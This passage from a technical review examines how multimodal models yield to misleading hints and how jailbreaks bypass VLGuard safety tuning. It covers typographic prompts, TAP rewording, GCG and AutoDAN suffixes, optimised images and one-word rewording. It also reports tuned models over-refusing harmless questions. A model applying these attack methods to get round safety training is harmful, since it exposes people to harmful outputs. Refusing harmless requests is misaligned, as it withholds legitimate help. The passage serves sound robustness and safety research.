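On absent objects alone, mPLUG-Owl2 went from 22.22% to 76.54% with the warning. A warning adds no visual information, so in many of these cases the model must already have had enough to notice that the object was missing and had not used it. This is encouraging for tuning, which would only need to teach the model to make a check it can already make.

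Part of the gain may have come from the warned models becoming more inclined to dispute any question, which would raise their scores because every MAD-Bench prompt is misleading. Qian and colleagues do not report how often these models "corrected" premises that were true. Even with the warning, LLaVA-1.5 accepted the false information in about four out of five cases.

### Misleading hints: 2,000 examples and twelve models

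False-premise tests have difficulty separating models that cannot see the error from models that see it and give in. Dang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, deal with this by asking each question twice. The model first answers normally. It then gets the same image and question with a misleading hint added, and the misleading rate is

misleading rate = (answers that change from right to wrong) / (answers that were right at first).

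Only questions the model has already answered correctly count, so a plain failure to recognise the object drops out.

Some hints are explicit and state that a wrong option is correct. Others are implicit and give no answer but add a misleading remark, such as that blue buses are rare in cities when the picture shows a blue bus. GPT-4o wrote the implicit hints. The test set, MUB, has about 2,500 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from six existing benchmarks. Dang and colleagues graded each question's difficulty by how many of twelve open models an explicit hint had misled: six for low, nine for medium and all twelve for high.

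They then tuned all twelve models (2.8 to 34 billion parameters) on 2,000 examples that did not overlap with the test. Half the examples had explicit hints and half had implicit ones. The table gives average misleading rates, calculated from the twelve models' individual results.

| Difficulty | Explicit, before | Explicit, after | Implicit, before | Implicit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48% | 5% | 76% | 25% |
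| Medium | 71% | 9% | 83% | 38% |
| High | 91% | 7% | 88% | 38% |

Across the three levels, the relative reduction is about 90% for explicit hints and 59% for implicit ones. The paper's headline starting rates, 67.19% and 80.67%, are slightly lower than those used here because they include five commercial systems that were not tuned. The reduction varied widely by model. On the hardest implicit hints, MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5's rate fell from 85% to 13%, but CogVLM-chat's fell only from 98% to 72%.

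Both kinds of hint were in the tuning data, so the difference between them does not measure transfer. It may mean that implicit hints are harder to learn from because each one is different. Explicit hints all work the same way, so a model can resist them by ignoring any sentence that announces an answer. This is harder with implicit hints because they look like ordinary context, and a model that ignored all context would often be wrong.

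#### Transfer to new questions and to new hints

Two further tests do measure transfer. In one, Dang and colleagues tried the tuned models on SEED-Bench, which had supplied none of the questions in MUB, and the protection extended to the new images and questions. The twelve models' average misleading rate there was 7.02%, compared with 53.95% before tuning, when the hints were explicit. If the hints after tuning were also explicit, as they appear to have been, that is a relative reduction of 87%, almost as large as on MUB.

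In the other test, they tuned models only on explicit hints and tested them on implicit ones. The misleading rate did not fall significantly. Changing the form of the pressure removed most of the benefit, even though the topic, the kind of question, and the task of keeping a correct answer stayed the same. A model that had learned to trust the image over unsupported text should have resisted both forms, so this is fairly strong evidence that tuning on explicit hints teaches something narrower.

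The models' treatment of *correct* hints suggests the same thing. Dang and colleagues counted how often a model that had first answered wrongly switched to the right answer when a hint supplied it. On SEED-Bench, this happened 82% of the time before tuning and 16% afterwards. The tuned models ignored most hints, including true ones, as we would expect if they had learned to disregard a certain kind of sentence. They accepted true hints about twice as often as false ones, so they may have done some checking. They may also have ignored true hints because they couldn't verify them, since they had already got these questions wrong.

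Ignoring hints did not make the models worse at the ordinary questions in MMStar and AI2D. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point on those two benchmarks and five points on MUB.

MUB contains only questions that many of these same models had failed, so the untuned models' misleading rate is higher on it than it would be on a random selection. SEED-Bench does not have this problem, and the rate still fell by a very large amount there after tuning. The untuned models also changed 62% of their correct answers when one mistaken character or word was added to the question, with no attempt to mislead. The misleading rate therefore partly measures general instability, and some of the improvement may come from answers becoming more stable.

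Dang and colleagues had much less success with warnings than with tuning. When they labelled the hint as misleading and told the models to ignore it, the average misleading rate was still 74%. This is broadly consistent with the MAD-Bench results, where warnings helped every model but most remained easy to fool.

### Prompting, supervised tuning and reinforcement learning compared

*Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares three remedies on the same questions. Its dataset, MMMC, has 20,000 image-question-answer triples, of which a random 2,000 formed the test set. A language model created each question by replacing an object, attribute or relationship in an ordinary question with something that contradicted the image, and people then checked the result.

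The first remedy was an instruction to check that the image contains what the question mentions. The second was supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind of instruction tuning, on 10,000 of the examples. The third was reinforcement learning on 1,000 examples, in which the model writes an answer and another language model compares it with the reference. The answer scores +1 if it has the same meaning as the reference and −1 if it does not.

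The table shows how often each model's answer assumed something that was not in the image. The two tuned columns are averages of three runs.

| Model | Untuned | Prompting | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.55% | 69.50% | 70.33% | 57.18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.60% | 84.70% | 52.28% | 29.78% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.00% | 50.00% | 42.83% | 31.27% |
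| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.55% | 59.95% | 32.78% | 16.78% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 47.95% | 37.35% | 32.02% | 20.45% |
| GPT-4o | 57.00% | 56.95% | – | – |

These rates come from GPT-4o-series judges. Zhang and colleagues also used Llama-3.3-70B as a judge, but that model also supplied the reinforcement learning rewards, so its ratings are less independent.

Prompting helped LLaVA-NeXT and the larger Qwen model but made the smaller Qwen model considerably worse. Supervised tuning helped every model except InstructBLIP, and reinforcement learning produced the lowest rate for all five. Zhang and colleagues attribute its advantage to the variety of answers the model generates during training. Supervised tuning rewards one wording per question, while reinforcement learning accepts any answer that corrects the premise. Reinforcement learning also used a tenth as many examples, so a larger training set does not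 explain its advantage. These results do not show whether it has the same advantage for harmful requests.

Supervised tuning did not help InstructBLIP. Its rate was unchanged according to the GPT judges and rose from 82.10% to 85.48% according to Llama. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model had never learned to recognise conflicts between text and image, and that the tuning data were not enough to teach it. This explanation fits the earlier evidence from warnings. Tuning may work best when it brings out an ability the model already has.

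The apparent improvement from reinforcement learning on InstructBLIP is not real. The result had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across runs, and average answer quality fell from 1.85 to 1.48 out of 4. During training, the model began to write long, repetitive and irrelevant text. Such answers may contain no false claims about the image, which lowers the hallucination rate without making the model more useful.

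#### How far these results carry over

Zhang and colleagues warn that supervised tuning ties a model to its tuning data and may cause overfitting and limited generalisation. They also say it mainly adapts the style of the model's answers and may bring only small gains on unseen data. Their experiment can't confirm or refute this, because the table reports results on a held-out split, and neither supervised tuning nor reinforcement learning was tested on a new kind of misleading question. Reinforcement learning did better on the held-out split.

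Zhang and colleagues also ran the tuned models on nine other benchmarks, mainly to see whether they had lost other abilities. LLaVA-NeXT improved on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and language-driven errors, after both kinds of tuning. The researchers take such gains as evidence that learning to recognise conflicts reduces other hallucinations too. But LLaVA-1.5, which improved the most on MMMC, hardly changed on any of the nine. If tuning had taught it to check text against images in general, we might expect at least some improvement on HallusionBench. Losses also varied by model. The larger Qwen model lost almost nothing on most tests, while InstructBLIP lost about half of its score on MMBench, a test of general ability, after supervised tuning.

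On MMMC, the models did best on questions about absent objects, less well on wrong attributes and worst on wrong relationships. Even GPT-4V had the most trouble with spatial relationships on MAD-Bench. A dataset made up mostly of questions about absent objects would therefore overstate the robustness of both the tuned and the untuned models.

None of these experiments tuned a model newer than Qwen2-VL, which dates from 2024. The untuned GPT-4o had a rate of 57% on MMMC, which shows that false premises were still a problem for a leading commercial system of that period. It doesn't show how well tuning would transfer in the stronger models released since.

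### Would more varied training data help?

Qian and colleagues attributed LRV-V1's poor performance to a lack of variety in its training data, and Dang and colleagues' explicit-to-implicit test suggests the same cause. A model that can fit its training data by ignoring one kind of sentence will not learn much else from more sentences of that kind. Dang and colleagues also found that the misleading rate levelled off after about 1,000 examples, which suggests that the number of examples soon stops being the limiting factor.

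SpuriVerse (2025) gives some support to the idea that variety helps. This benchmark tests models on image features that lead them to a wrong answer because the features usually go with that answer. The best untuned model answered 35.0% of the questions correctly, while a model tuned on synthetic examples of such features reached 78.4%. The tuned model may have started from a different score, so the 43-point difference is not necessarily one model's gain.

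The questions in SpuriVerse also differ from adversarial prompts because the misleading element is in the image, and the text contains no false claim. Success on them shows at most that training on varied examples can weaken a model's reliance on visual shortcuts. A corresponding experiment for misleading questions would train a model on several forms of false premise and hint, leave one form out, and test the model on that form alongside true-premise questions with the same structure.

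## Does training a model to refuse protect it against new kinds of attack?

Tuning on misleading hints helped much more with new images and questions than with a new kind of hint. An attacker whose harmful request is refused will look for a prompt that the tuning did not cover, so new forms of harmful request are usually deliberate. The most useful evidence on whether trained refusals work against such prompts comes from VLGuard, because several teams have attacked models tuned on it. Their results range from complete protection to none, sometimes for what looks like the same attack. All the models they tuned on VLGuard date from 2023, so the results provide little direct evidence about current systems.

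### What the tuning data contain

Zong and colleagues took VLGuard's 2,000 training images from five existing collections:

| Collection | Training images | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Alert | 900 | Flickr photographs, labelled private or public |
| Hateful Memes | 500 | Synthetic memes, including hate speech |
| Harmful Object Dataset | 300 | Weapons, blood, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures |
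| Bad Ads | 200 | Clickbait and deceptive advertisements |
| Harmful Political Memes | 100 | Real memes about politics |

An image-capable version of GPT-4 sorted the images into harmful and harmless, then wrote the instructions and answers. Every image, harmful or not, comes with exactly one refusal, so refusals make up about two-thirds of the roughly 3,000 instruction-and-answer pairs.

GPT-4's labels are imperfect. One of the researchers judged 100 images without knowing the labels and agreed with 81 of them. Of the 50 images GPT-4 had labeled safe, the researcher considered 11 harmful.

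### Mixed and post-hoc tuning

Mixed tuning adds VLGuard to the model's original training data. For LLaVA-1.5, VLGuard makes up about 0.3% of the data in the second training stage. Post-hoc tuning trains a finished model on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs.

The table shows how Zong and colleagues' two versions of that model did on their own tests. In all but the last two rows, an attack counts as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a fixed list of refusals.

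| Test | Untuned | Mixed | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard: harmless image, harmful instruction | 87.46% | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| VLGuard: harmful image | 72.62% | 0.90% | 0.23% |
| AdvBench: plain harmful requests, text only | 6.45% | 0.19% | 0.00% |
| AdvBench with an added instruction to agree | 78.27% | 10.58% | 13.08% |
| FigStep (typographic prompts) | 90.40% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| TAP (automated rewording) | 62.00% | 20.00% | 34.00% |
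| Optimised image (share of toxic outputs) | 49.05% | 41.50% | 37.90% |

Matching refusal phrases is a crude way to score answers, but a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard, gave similar results on FigStep and on the AdvBench prompts with the added instruction.

Neither version is clearly more robust. Mixed tuning did better against TAP, and post-hoc tuning did better against the optimised image. The TAP rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a test of about 50 prompts. With so few prompts, the difference between 10 and 17 successes could easily be due to chance.

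The paper's title claims safety at almost no cost, which seems fair for ordinary tasks. The mixed model's average on two benchmarks of questions about images rose slightly, from 61.42 to 62.63, and in a small blind comparison on harmless prompts, people preferred its answers exactly half the time. The drawback is clearer on XSTest's harmless questions, which contain alarming words. The untuned model answered 91.2% of them, the mixed model 82.4%, and the post-hoc model 80.8%. Without the 5,000 ordinary examples, post-hoc tuning would have lowered this to 41.6%. Text-only ordinary examples worked about as well as those with images.

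However, XSTest has no images and probably understates the problem. In Chen and colleagues' test, the mixed model refused more than two-thirds of SPA-VL's harmless questions, which do have images.

### The case that a small dataset is enough

One possible reason that 2,000 images protect a model against requests they do not cover is that they only have to restore the safety training that visual instruction tuning had undone. In line with this, Zong and colleagues found that a small number of safety examples was enough to improve the model's responses to plain harmful requests, while larger amounts mainly helped when the requests included an added instruction to agree.

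Recovery can't be the whole explanation. Vicuna-1.5-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, failed to refuse 69.42% of the AdvBench requests that carried the added instruction. The mixed model failed to refuse 10.58%, so it learned to resist an attack that Vicuna had resisted poorly.

To test whether the refusals extend to new topics, Zong and colleagues tuned the model on 500 of their images with all the privacy examples removed. It still refused every privacy-related prompt in the harmful-image part of the test set. This is evidence of transfer between topics, but only the topic changed. The test instructions came from the same GPT-4 procedure as the tuning instructions, and harmful images of every other kind had been paired with refusals during tuning. A model that had learned to refuse whenever an image looked suspicious would also have passed. The experiment also left out only one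 category, and we can't assume that others, such as cybercrime, would behave like privacy.

Tuning on VLGuard, whose examples all include an image, also improved the model's refusals of text-only requests. Text-only tuning did not carry over to image-based attacks in the same way. When Zong and colleagues used a text-only safety dataset instead, the rate on AdvBench with the added instruction fell to 8.90%, slightly better than with VLGuard, but the rate on FigStep fell only from 90.40% to 87.00%.

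The text-only data also barely lowered the rate for VLGuard's harmful typed instructions about harmless images, from 87.46% to 85.13%. This seems odd, because the harmful part of those prompts is typed. Perhaps adding any image weakens a refusal that the model learned without one. A simpler explanation is that many of VLGuard's "harmful" instructions are mild. One asks the model to recommend the health supplements in an advertisement, which a model tuned to refuse serious crimes has little reason to refuse.

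### When the attacker responds to the defence

In the last two rows of the table, the attacker works directly against the model under test and can adapt the attack to how the tuned model behaves, which isn't possible with a prompt that has a fixed form.

TAP is a black-box attack in which a second language model rewords a request repeatedly, using the target's responses to refine the promising versions. It succeeded on 20% of requests against the mixed model and 34% against the post-hoc one. These are relative reductions of 68% and 45% from the untuned model's rate, much smaller than the reductions on FigStep. The attacker also needed more queries, about 21 on average compared with 16 for the untuned model. Zong and colleagues limited the search depth to save computing time and used a fairly weak attacker, Vicuna-7B, so a stronger attack would probably succeed more often.

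Tuning helped much less against the optimised image, which is a white-box attack. With an ordinary image and no attack, 39.01% of the untuned model's outputs in this test were toxic, compared with 19.33% of the mixed model's. The attack raised these figures to 49.05% and 41.50%, shrinking the mixed model's advantage from about 20 percentage points to fewer than 8. Both tuned models were still somewhat safer than the untuned one under attack.

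Zong and colleagues describe VLGuard as an initial layer of safety against common attacks, and they leave white-box attacks to future work. Their results support that claim. They don't support the stronger claim that the model has learned to recognise harmful requests in any form, though readers could easily conclude this from the rows of zeros.

### An independent test with six attacks

Yin and colleagues tested the tuned LLaVA-1.5 models that the VLGuard team had released, to compare them with their own defence. They do not say whether these were the mixed or the post-hoc versions. Four of their attacks are white-box, and the attacker ran them on the tuned models, with access to their weights. The rates below are averages of the 7B and 13B models.

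| Attack | What the attacker changes | Untuned | Tuned on VLGuard | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Moves the key harmful words into a generated picture | 25.31% | 0.00% | 100% |
| FigStep | Writes the whole request in an image | 43.00% | 1.00% | 98% |
| VAA | Optimises an image to encourage toxic text | 48.75% | 8.75% | 82% |
| GCG | Adds an optimised, meaningless string to the text | 63.00% | 52.50% | 17% |
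| AutoDAN | Adds optimised but readable text | 82.50% | 71.00% | 14% |
| ImgJP | Optimises an image to encourage agreement with requests | 67.00% | 62.00% | 7% |

The tuning protected almost completely against the two black-box attacks but only slightly against three of the four white-box ones. AutoDAN's additions are ordinary language, and they worked better than GCG's unreadable strings, so unreadable input doesn't explain why the tuning fails. The protection also doesn't depend on whether the attacker uses the image or the text.

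The averages hide a large difference between the two models:

| Attack | 7B, untuned → tuned | 13B, untuned → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| VAA | 42.5% → 10% | 55% → 7.5% |
| GCG | 62% → 79% | 64% → 26% |
| AutoDAN | 89% → 81% | 76% → 61% |
| ImgJP | 75% → 88% | 59% → 36% |

Tuning made the 7B model worse against both GCG and ImgJP, while the 13B model improved considerably. The 52.5% average for GCG is therefore not representative of either model.

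It is safer to conclude that safety fine-tuning gave the 7B model no measurable protection against these two attacks than that it harmed the model. With 100 test requests per attack, increases of 13 and 17 percentage points would be unlikely to arise from the choice of requests alone. But ImgJP uses one image for all 100 requests, and GCG uses one string, so a search that happens to go well improves every result together. Yin and colleagues do not report repeated searches.

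The same caution applies to the idea that larger models gain more from tuning, since the comparison covers only two sizes and the pattern does not hold for every attack. For example, the mixed 13B model did no better than the 7B one against the targeted rewordings devised by Chen and colleagues.

#### Two optimised images, two results

Tuning stopped most VAA attacks but hardly any ImgJP ones, which is surprising because both use the model's weights to alter an image. Yin and colleagues didn't limit how much either attack could change the image, so the difference isn't due to one attack having to make subtler changes.

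A likely reason is that the attacks have different goals. ImgJP searches for an image that makes the model begin by agreeing to a set of harmful requests. This directly opposes the trained refusal, which also begins with the first words of the answer. VAA searches for an image that makes passages of toxic text more probable. The search uses no requests, and the attacker then pairs the image with requests it was not built for. A model may have become better at refusing without becoming much less able to produce toxic language, in which case VAA is a poor test of the refusals. GCG is also designed to produce agreement, and its results resemble ImgJP's. However, nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the goal of the attack, and the two tests also used different requests.

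Zong and colleagues also used VAA for their own optimised image, but they found a much smaller benefit for the 7B model, with relative reductions of 15% (mixed) and 23% (post-hoc) compared with 76% here. This difference is also puzzling, especially because they restricted how far each pixel could change, which should have made the attack weaker.

Differences in scoring probably explain much of the discrepancy. Zong and colleagues used an automatic classifier to detect toxic language. Yin and colleagues gave the model 40 harmful instructions and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether each answer contained detailed harmful content. Insults would count in the first test but might not count in the second, and a refusal is a natural response to an explicit harmful instruction. The second test is also small, so a rate of 10% represents only four answers.

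### Why a suffix attack succeeds 5.54% or 79% of the time

The disagreement over suffixes is larger. Chen and colleagues found that a computed GCG string succeeded on only 5.54% of prompts against the mixed 7B model and 4.07% against the post-hoc model. Yin and colleagues found a rate of 79% against the 7B model they tested. All three models are versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B tuned on VLGuard, and both attacks are called GCG.

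| | Chen and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model used to compute the string | Untuned | Tuned |
| Requests used to compute it | One, with an image | 25, text only |
| Test prompts | VLGuard's harmful test prompts | 100 other requests from AdvBench |
| What the judge looks for | A relevant, detailed answer | Detailed harmful content |
| Success on the untuned model | 72.90% | 62% |
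| Success on the tuned model | 5.54% or 4.07% | 79% |

The first row matters most because only Yin and colleagues fitted their string to the defended model. The two results are compatible if tuning changes the model enough that a string fitted to the old weights stops working, but a new search can still find one that works on the new weights.

The judge is unlikely to explain the gap. Yin and colleagues told theirs to reject answers that only promise to help, which should lower their rate, yet it is the higher of the two. The number of tries doesn't explain the gap either, because Chen and colleagues allowed three per prompt and counted any success, which should have raised their lower rate.

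The unfamiliar test prompts are a more plausible explanation for the 79% success rate, but they are not enough to produce it without an effective attack. The tuned model does best on VLGuard's own test set, and AdvBench is less like the data it was tuned on. Even so, the tuned models refused almost all of AdvBench's plain requests.

The remaining factor is the strength of the string. The carried-over string was weak even against the untuned model, while the one that Yin and colleagues built from 25 requests seems to have been far stronger. Its success rate on AdvBench was 62%, compared with the 6.45% that Zong and colleagues had measured for plain requests to the same untuned model. A stronger carried-over string might well have had a success rate above 5.54%.

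It is hard to say how much stronger the meaningless string could have been, but the added instruction to agree gives some indication. That instruction is also a suffix, was tested on AdvBench requests, and succeeded 78.27% of the time against the untuned model. Nobody had fitted it to the tuned model, where it succeeded on 10.58% of requests after mixed tuning and 13.08% after post-hoc tuning. A powerful suffix therefore mostly failed without adaptation, even on less familiar requests, so adaptation best explains most of the gap. The comparison isn't decisive, because a readable instruction and a meaningless string may work in different ways. To settle the question, an experiment would compute one string on each model by the same procedure and try both strings on both models.

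The 79% figure also counts against Chen and colleagues' view that optimised strings are a minor weakness.

For an open model such as LLaVA, the adaptive result is the relevant one in practice. An attacker who can reach a model only through a paid service can't run GCG on it directly, but can use TAP instead of relying on strings carried over from other models. TAP needs only the model's answers and succeeded 20% to 34% of the time.

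### How unseen are the typographic prompts?

The near-perfect results on FigStep are the strongest evidence for VLGuard, and they hold under different scoring methods. Zong and colleagues counted missing refusals, and the rate fell from 90.40% for the untuned 7B model to 0% after tuning. Yin and colleagues counted detailed harmful answers, and the rate fell from 40% to 2%. Jia and colleagues also measured 0.00% for a tuned LLaVA-1.5 in OmniSafeBench-MM.

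VLGuard contains no FigStep prompts, but many of its images contain text. Memes and advertisements make up 800 of its 2,000 training images, and most such images include text. Zong and colleagues do not report how many of the training images contain text, so 40% is only a rough estimate. In one example from the dataset, the typed instruction asks the model to follow medical advice that appears in the image, and the reference answer is a refusal. A FigStep prompt has much the same structure, with a typed request that refers to harmful content written in the image.

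FigStep and VLGuard also overlap in topic. FigStep covers ten subjects that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and Zong and colleagues used the two companies' guidance to choose VLGuard's categories. Both datasets include hateful content, privacy, and legal, medical and financial advice. But FigStep also covers malware, which is not among VLGuard's named categories, so FigStep's near-zero rates suggest some transfer to new topics.

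FigStep is new mostly in the appearance of its images, which show plain text on a white background instead of a meme or an advertisement. MM-SafetyBench differs a little more because it places the harmful words beneath a picture from an image generator, but it still writes them out and pairs them with a harmless typed request. Text-only safety data hardly affected FigStep, so the images in VLGuard clearly helped. Researchers could find out whether the writing in those images was responsible by removing the memes and advertisements, tuning the model again and repeating the test, much as Zong and colleagues did with privacy.

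A model could also reach a rate of zero by learning to refuse anything in FigStep's format, because the images look alike and the typed requests hardly vary. The tuned model has not simply learned to refuse images with writing. In tests by Chen and colleagues, its accuracy on TextVQA, a set of ordinary questions about text in pictures, barely changed (58.23% before mixed tuning and 57.80% after). But those questions are about what the writing says and don't require the model to carry out a written request. None of these teams reports giving a tuned model harmless requests in FigStep's format.

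Results for MiniGPT-v2, another open model from 2023, suggest that FigStep is easy for a tuned model. After mixed tuning on VLGuard, it failed on 0% of FigStep, which was unfamiliar to it, but on 10.18% of the harmful images in VLGuard's own test set, which came from the same collections as its training images. FigStep spells out the harm in words, while a harmful photograph may contain none, so the model has to recognize the harm from what the photograph shows. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* similarly attributes the failures of existing safety tuning in difficult cases to weak reasoning about what images show.

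## Why can a change of one word undo safety fine-tuning?

LLaVA-1.5-7B tuned on VLGuard refuses almost every harmful question in VLGuard's own test set, but it answers many of them when they are changed to begin with "what". Chen et al. (ICLR 2026) attribute this to the wording of the tuning questions.

### A pattern in the tuning data

Chen and colleagues counted the first words of the instructions in VLGuard, which pairs harmless instructions with answers and harmful ones with refusals. More than 80% of the harmless instructions began with "What", and every instruction that began with "Share" was harmful.

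The first word of a question says almost nothing about harm, but in this dataset it says a lot about the reference answer. For an opening word w, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a refusal:

P(refused | w) / P(answered | w) = [P(w | refused) / P(w | answered)] · [P(refused) / P(answered)].

About two-thirds of VLGuard's examples are refusals, so the last factor is about 2. If a word opens 80% of the answered questions and 5% of the refused ones (the 5% is only for illustration), the odds of a refusal are (0.05 / 0.80) · 2 = 0.125, a probability of about 11%. For "share", P(w | answered) is zero, so within VLGuard the word always comes with a refusal. Relying on these words therefore lowers the training loss, whether or not the model understands the request.

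The ordinary data in mixed tuning can weaken the link between "share" and refusal only if some of its instructions also begin with "share".

### What happens when the opening word changes

To test whether the model had learned this pattern, Chen and colleagues rewrote harmful questions to begin with "what". They call this a one-word attack, although the rest of the sentence often has to change too. This targeted rewording, described earlier, raised the mixed model's attack success rate on VLGuard from 0.23% to 24.66% with one try and 54.98% with three. Easier phrasing and repeated tries account for part of the increase, since the untuned model's rate also rose, from 64.25% to 74.43% with one try and 90.27% with three.

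The paper reports the one-try result as 29% in its chart but 24.66% in its table. In the table, another 5.20% of answers were neither refusals nor relevant to the question, so the chart may use a looser definition of success, or a different set of rewordings.

The three-try attack also worked on the other benchmarks:

| Test | Untuned, original → reworded | Mixed tuning, original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
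| VLGuard | 64.25% → 90.27% | 0.23% → 54.98% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 48.81% → 91.27% | 0.60% → 48.81% |
| FigStep | 62.00% → 86.00% | 0.00% → 20.00% |
| SPA-VL | 46.42% → 52.08% | 14.34% → 37.73% |

The FigStep and MM-SafetyBench rows show that VLGuard tuning's near-perfect scores on those tests depend on how the typed question is worded. Rewording the question brought back many harmful answers, even though the harmful words are in the image. On MM-SafetyBench, the tuned model failed on reworded prompts exactly as often as the untuned model had failed on the originals.

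The tuned model clearly uses more than the opening word. It still refused 70.14% of the VLGuard questions after one rewording, and it remained safer than the untuned model on every test in the table. It could also be relying on an understanding of the request or on a different shortcut, such as refusing when an image looks suspicious.

#### Was it really the word?

Rewording a question may also make it milder. One of the paper's examples asks what could be used to create a promotion, which sounds harmless without the accompanying picture. The judge's instructions didn't mention harm, so the judge could have counted a reasonable answer to a softened question as a successful attack.

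A token-masking test partly addresses this concern. Chen and colleagues replaced individual words of a question with a blank placeholder and measured how the probability of a refusal changed. The probability rose sharply when they masked "what" in the reworded harmful questions and fell when they masked "share" in harmless ones. The rest of the sentence stayed the same, so a softer topic can't explain either change. Masking leaves the question ungrammatical, but bad grammar alone would not obviously raise the probability in one case and lower it in the other.

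Even more convincing results come from another LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was tuned on different data (30,000 SPA-VL examples) with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. Many of SPA-VL's harmful questions begin with "what", and for this model the word had the opposite effect. Rewording harmless questions to begin with "what" doubled the refusal rate, from about 39% to 79%. If "what" simply made questions gentler, it should have reduced refusals here too. The model's attack success rate also rose, from about 12% to nearly 30%, when harmful questions began with a word that is rare in SPA-VL. This fits a slightly different explanation, that the model reverts to its earlier behavior when the phrasing is unfamiliar.

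With noise, blur or altered colours in the picture, the mixed model's three-try rate on VLGuard stayed between 54% and 55%, so the shortcut appears to be in the text.

### The same shortcut causes over-refusal

If the model has learned to associate "share" with refusal, it should refuse harmless questions that begin with that word. In one of the paper's examples, the tuned model refuses when asked to "share" the type of drink in the image. After one such rewording, the tuned model's refusal rate on VLGuard's harmless questions rose from 4.48% to 91.76%, while the untuned model's stayed at 0.36%.

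This is better evidence of a shortcut than the attack is. It doesn't depend on several tries or on a judge's view of what counts as a harmful answer. The rewording also had no effect on the untuned model, so the tuning must have created the association.

"Share" also had a stronger effect than "What", much as one would expect from the training data. "Share" never appears with an answered question in VLGuard, and it produced refusals almost every time. "What" prevented a refusal in only about 30% of cases, perhaps because some refused training questions also begin with it.

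Refusals can spread to harmless requests through more than their opening words. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied this broader problem in text-only models in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of harmful training requests and keep the harmless context, which they call a "refusal trigger". For example, a request about stealing documents from an office became one about retrieving them legally.

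An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.63% of these harmless requests before safety tuning. After tuning on harmful examples alone, it refused all of them. Even when ordinary examples received 80% of the weight in the loss, it refused 71.37%. That figure fell to 45.38% when the researchers rephrased the requests until they had little in common with the originals. Refusals were therefore most frequent for requests similar to the training examples, so the measured refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless questions are tested.

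*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation of how this happens during training by tracking how much a training step on one prompt changes a model's response to another. In a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, steps on toxic prompts particularly strongly affected responses to prompts that only looked toxic. Learning to refuse a toxic prompt therefore also made the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resembled it.

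### More refusals or better discrimination?

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, distinguish "safety shift", a general increase in refusals, from "harmfulness discrimination", a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To measure the two separately, they ask the model whether it would refuse a prompt and read off the probability p that it assigns to refusing. They then calculate

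mean shift = (average p with the defence) − (average p without it)

for harmful and harmless prompts separately, and

distance change = D(with the defence) − D(without it),

where D measures how far apart the distributions of p are for harmful and harmless prompts. The measure they suggest is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. A defence that only makes the model more cautious moves both averages up without increasing the distance.

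They applied this to LLaVA-1.5-13B using MM-SafetyBench, to which they had added harmless prompts. Safety training and safety reminders in the system prompt mostly produced a shift. Discrimination improved when the model first described the image or stated the purpose of the request, then answered with that text in its context. They found the same pattern in LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and Pixtral, three open models from 2024.

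The safety training in this analysis used SPA-VL, so its results may not apply to VLGuard. A model's answers about what it would refuse are also an imperfect guide to what it does refuse, with a rank correlation of 0.59 across the defences.

Long and colleagues also tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and recorded its answers. The table shows the share of prompts the model refused, calculated from their results. The MOSSBench benchmark contains harmless questions that may look alarming and some clearly harmful ones.

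| Tuning data | MM-SafetyBench, harmful | MM-SafetyBench, harmless | MOSSBench, harmful | MOSSBench, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 2% | 14% | 3% |
| VLGuard only | 100% | 91% | 90% | 79% |
| VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | 97% | 57% | 76% | 42% |
| SPA-VL and 5,000 ordinary examples | 20% | 5% | 50% | 12% |

After tuning on VLGuard alone, the model refused nearly everything. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose from 4 to 9 percentage points on MM-SafetyBench and stayed at 11 on MOSSBench, despite a large increase in refusals. Adding ordinary examples widened the gaps to 40 and 34 points, though the model still refused about half of the harmless prompts.

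Even the wider gaps don't prove that the tuning taught the model to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses whenever p is at least 0.5, and p is 0.4 for every harmful prompt and 0.2 for every harmless one, so it refuses nothing. If tuning adds 0.2 to both, the model refuses all the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, although it separates the two groups no better than before. To tell whether VLGuard tuning did more than shift p in this way, we would need the full distributions of p for the tuned model, as well as its refusal rates.

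The word shortcut can exist alongside a general shift toward refusal. Fine-tuning may move the model closer to refusing every question, while the opening word still determines whether it refuses many of them.

### Machine unlearning as a remedy

Chen and colleagues argue that training the model on refusals as reference answers causes the problem. They propose machine unlearning instead, further training intended to remove the influence of particular data or knowledge from an already trained model. The objective still has two parts, as in safety fine-tuning, but the loss on unsafe data, ℓ_u, no longer trains the model to imitate refusals.

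They adapted two methods from text-only models. The first, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), uses the loss

ℓ_u = average over unsafe x of ‖M_θ(x) − c · v‖².

Here M_θ(x) stands for the model's internal vectors at layers 4, 5 and 6, v is a random vector, and c is its scale (10 in these experiments). Each x is a harmful question followed by a harmful answer. The loss is smallest when x produces meaningless internal vectors, so the later layers have little information for producing a useful answer.

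The second method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the probability π_θ(x) under the current model with its value π_ref(x) before unlearning:

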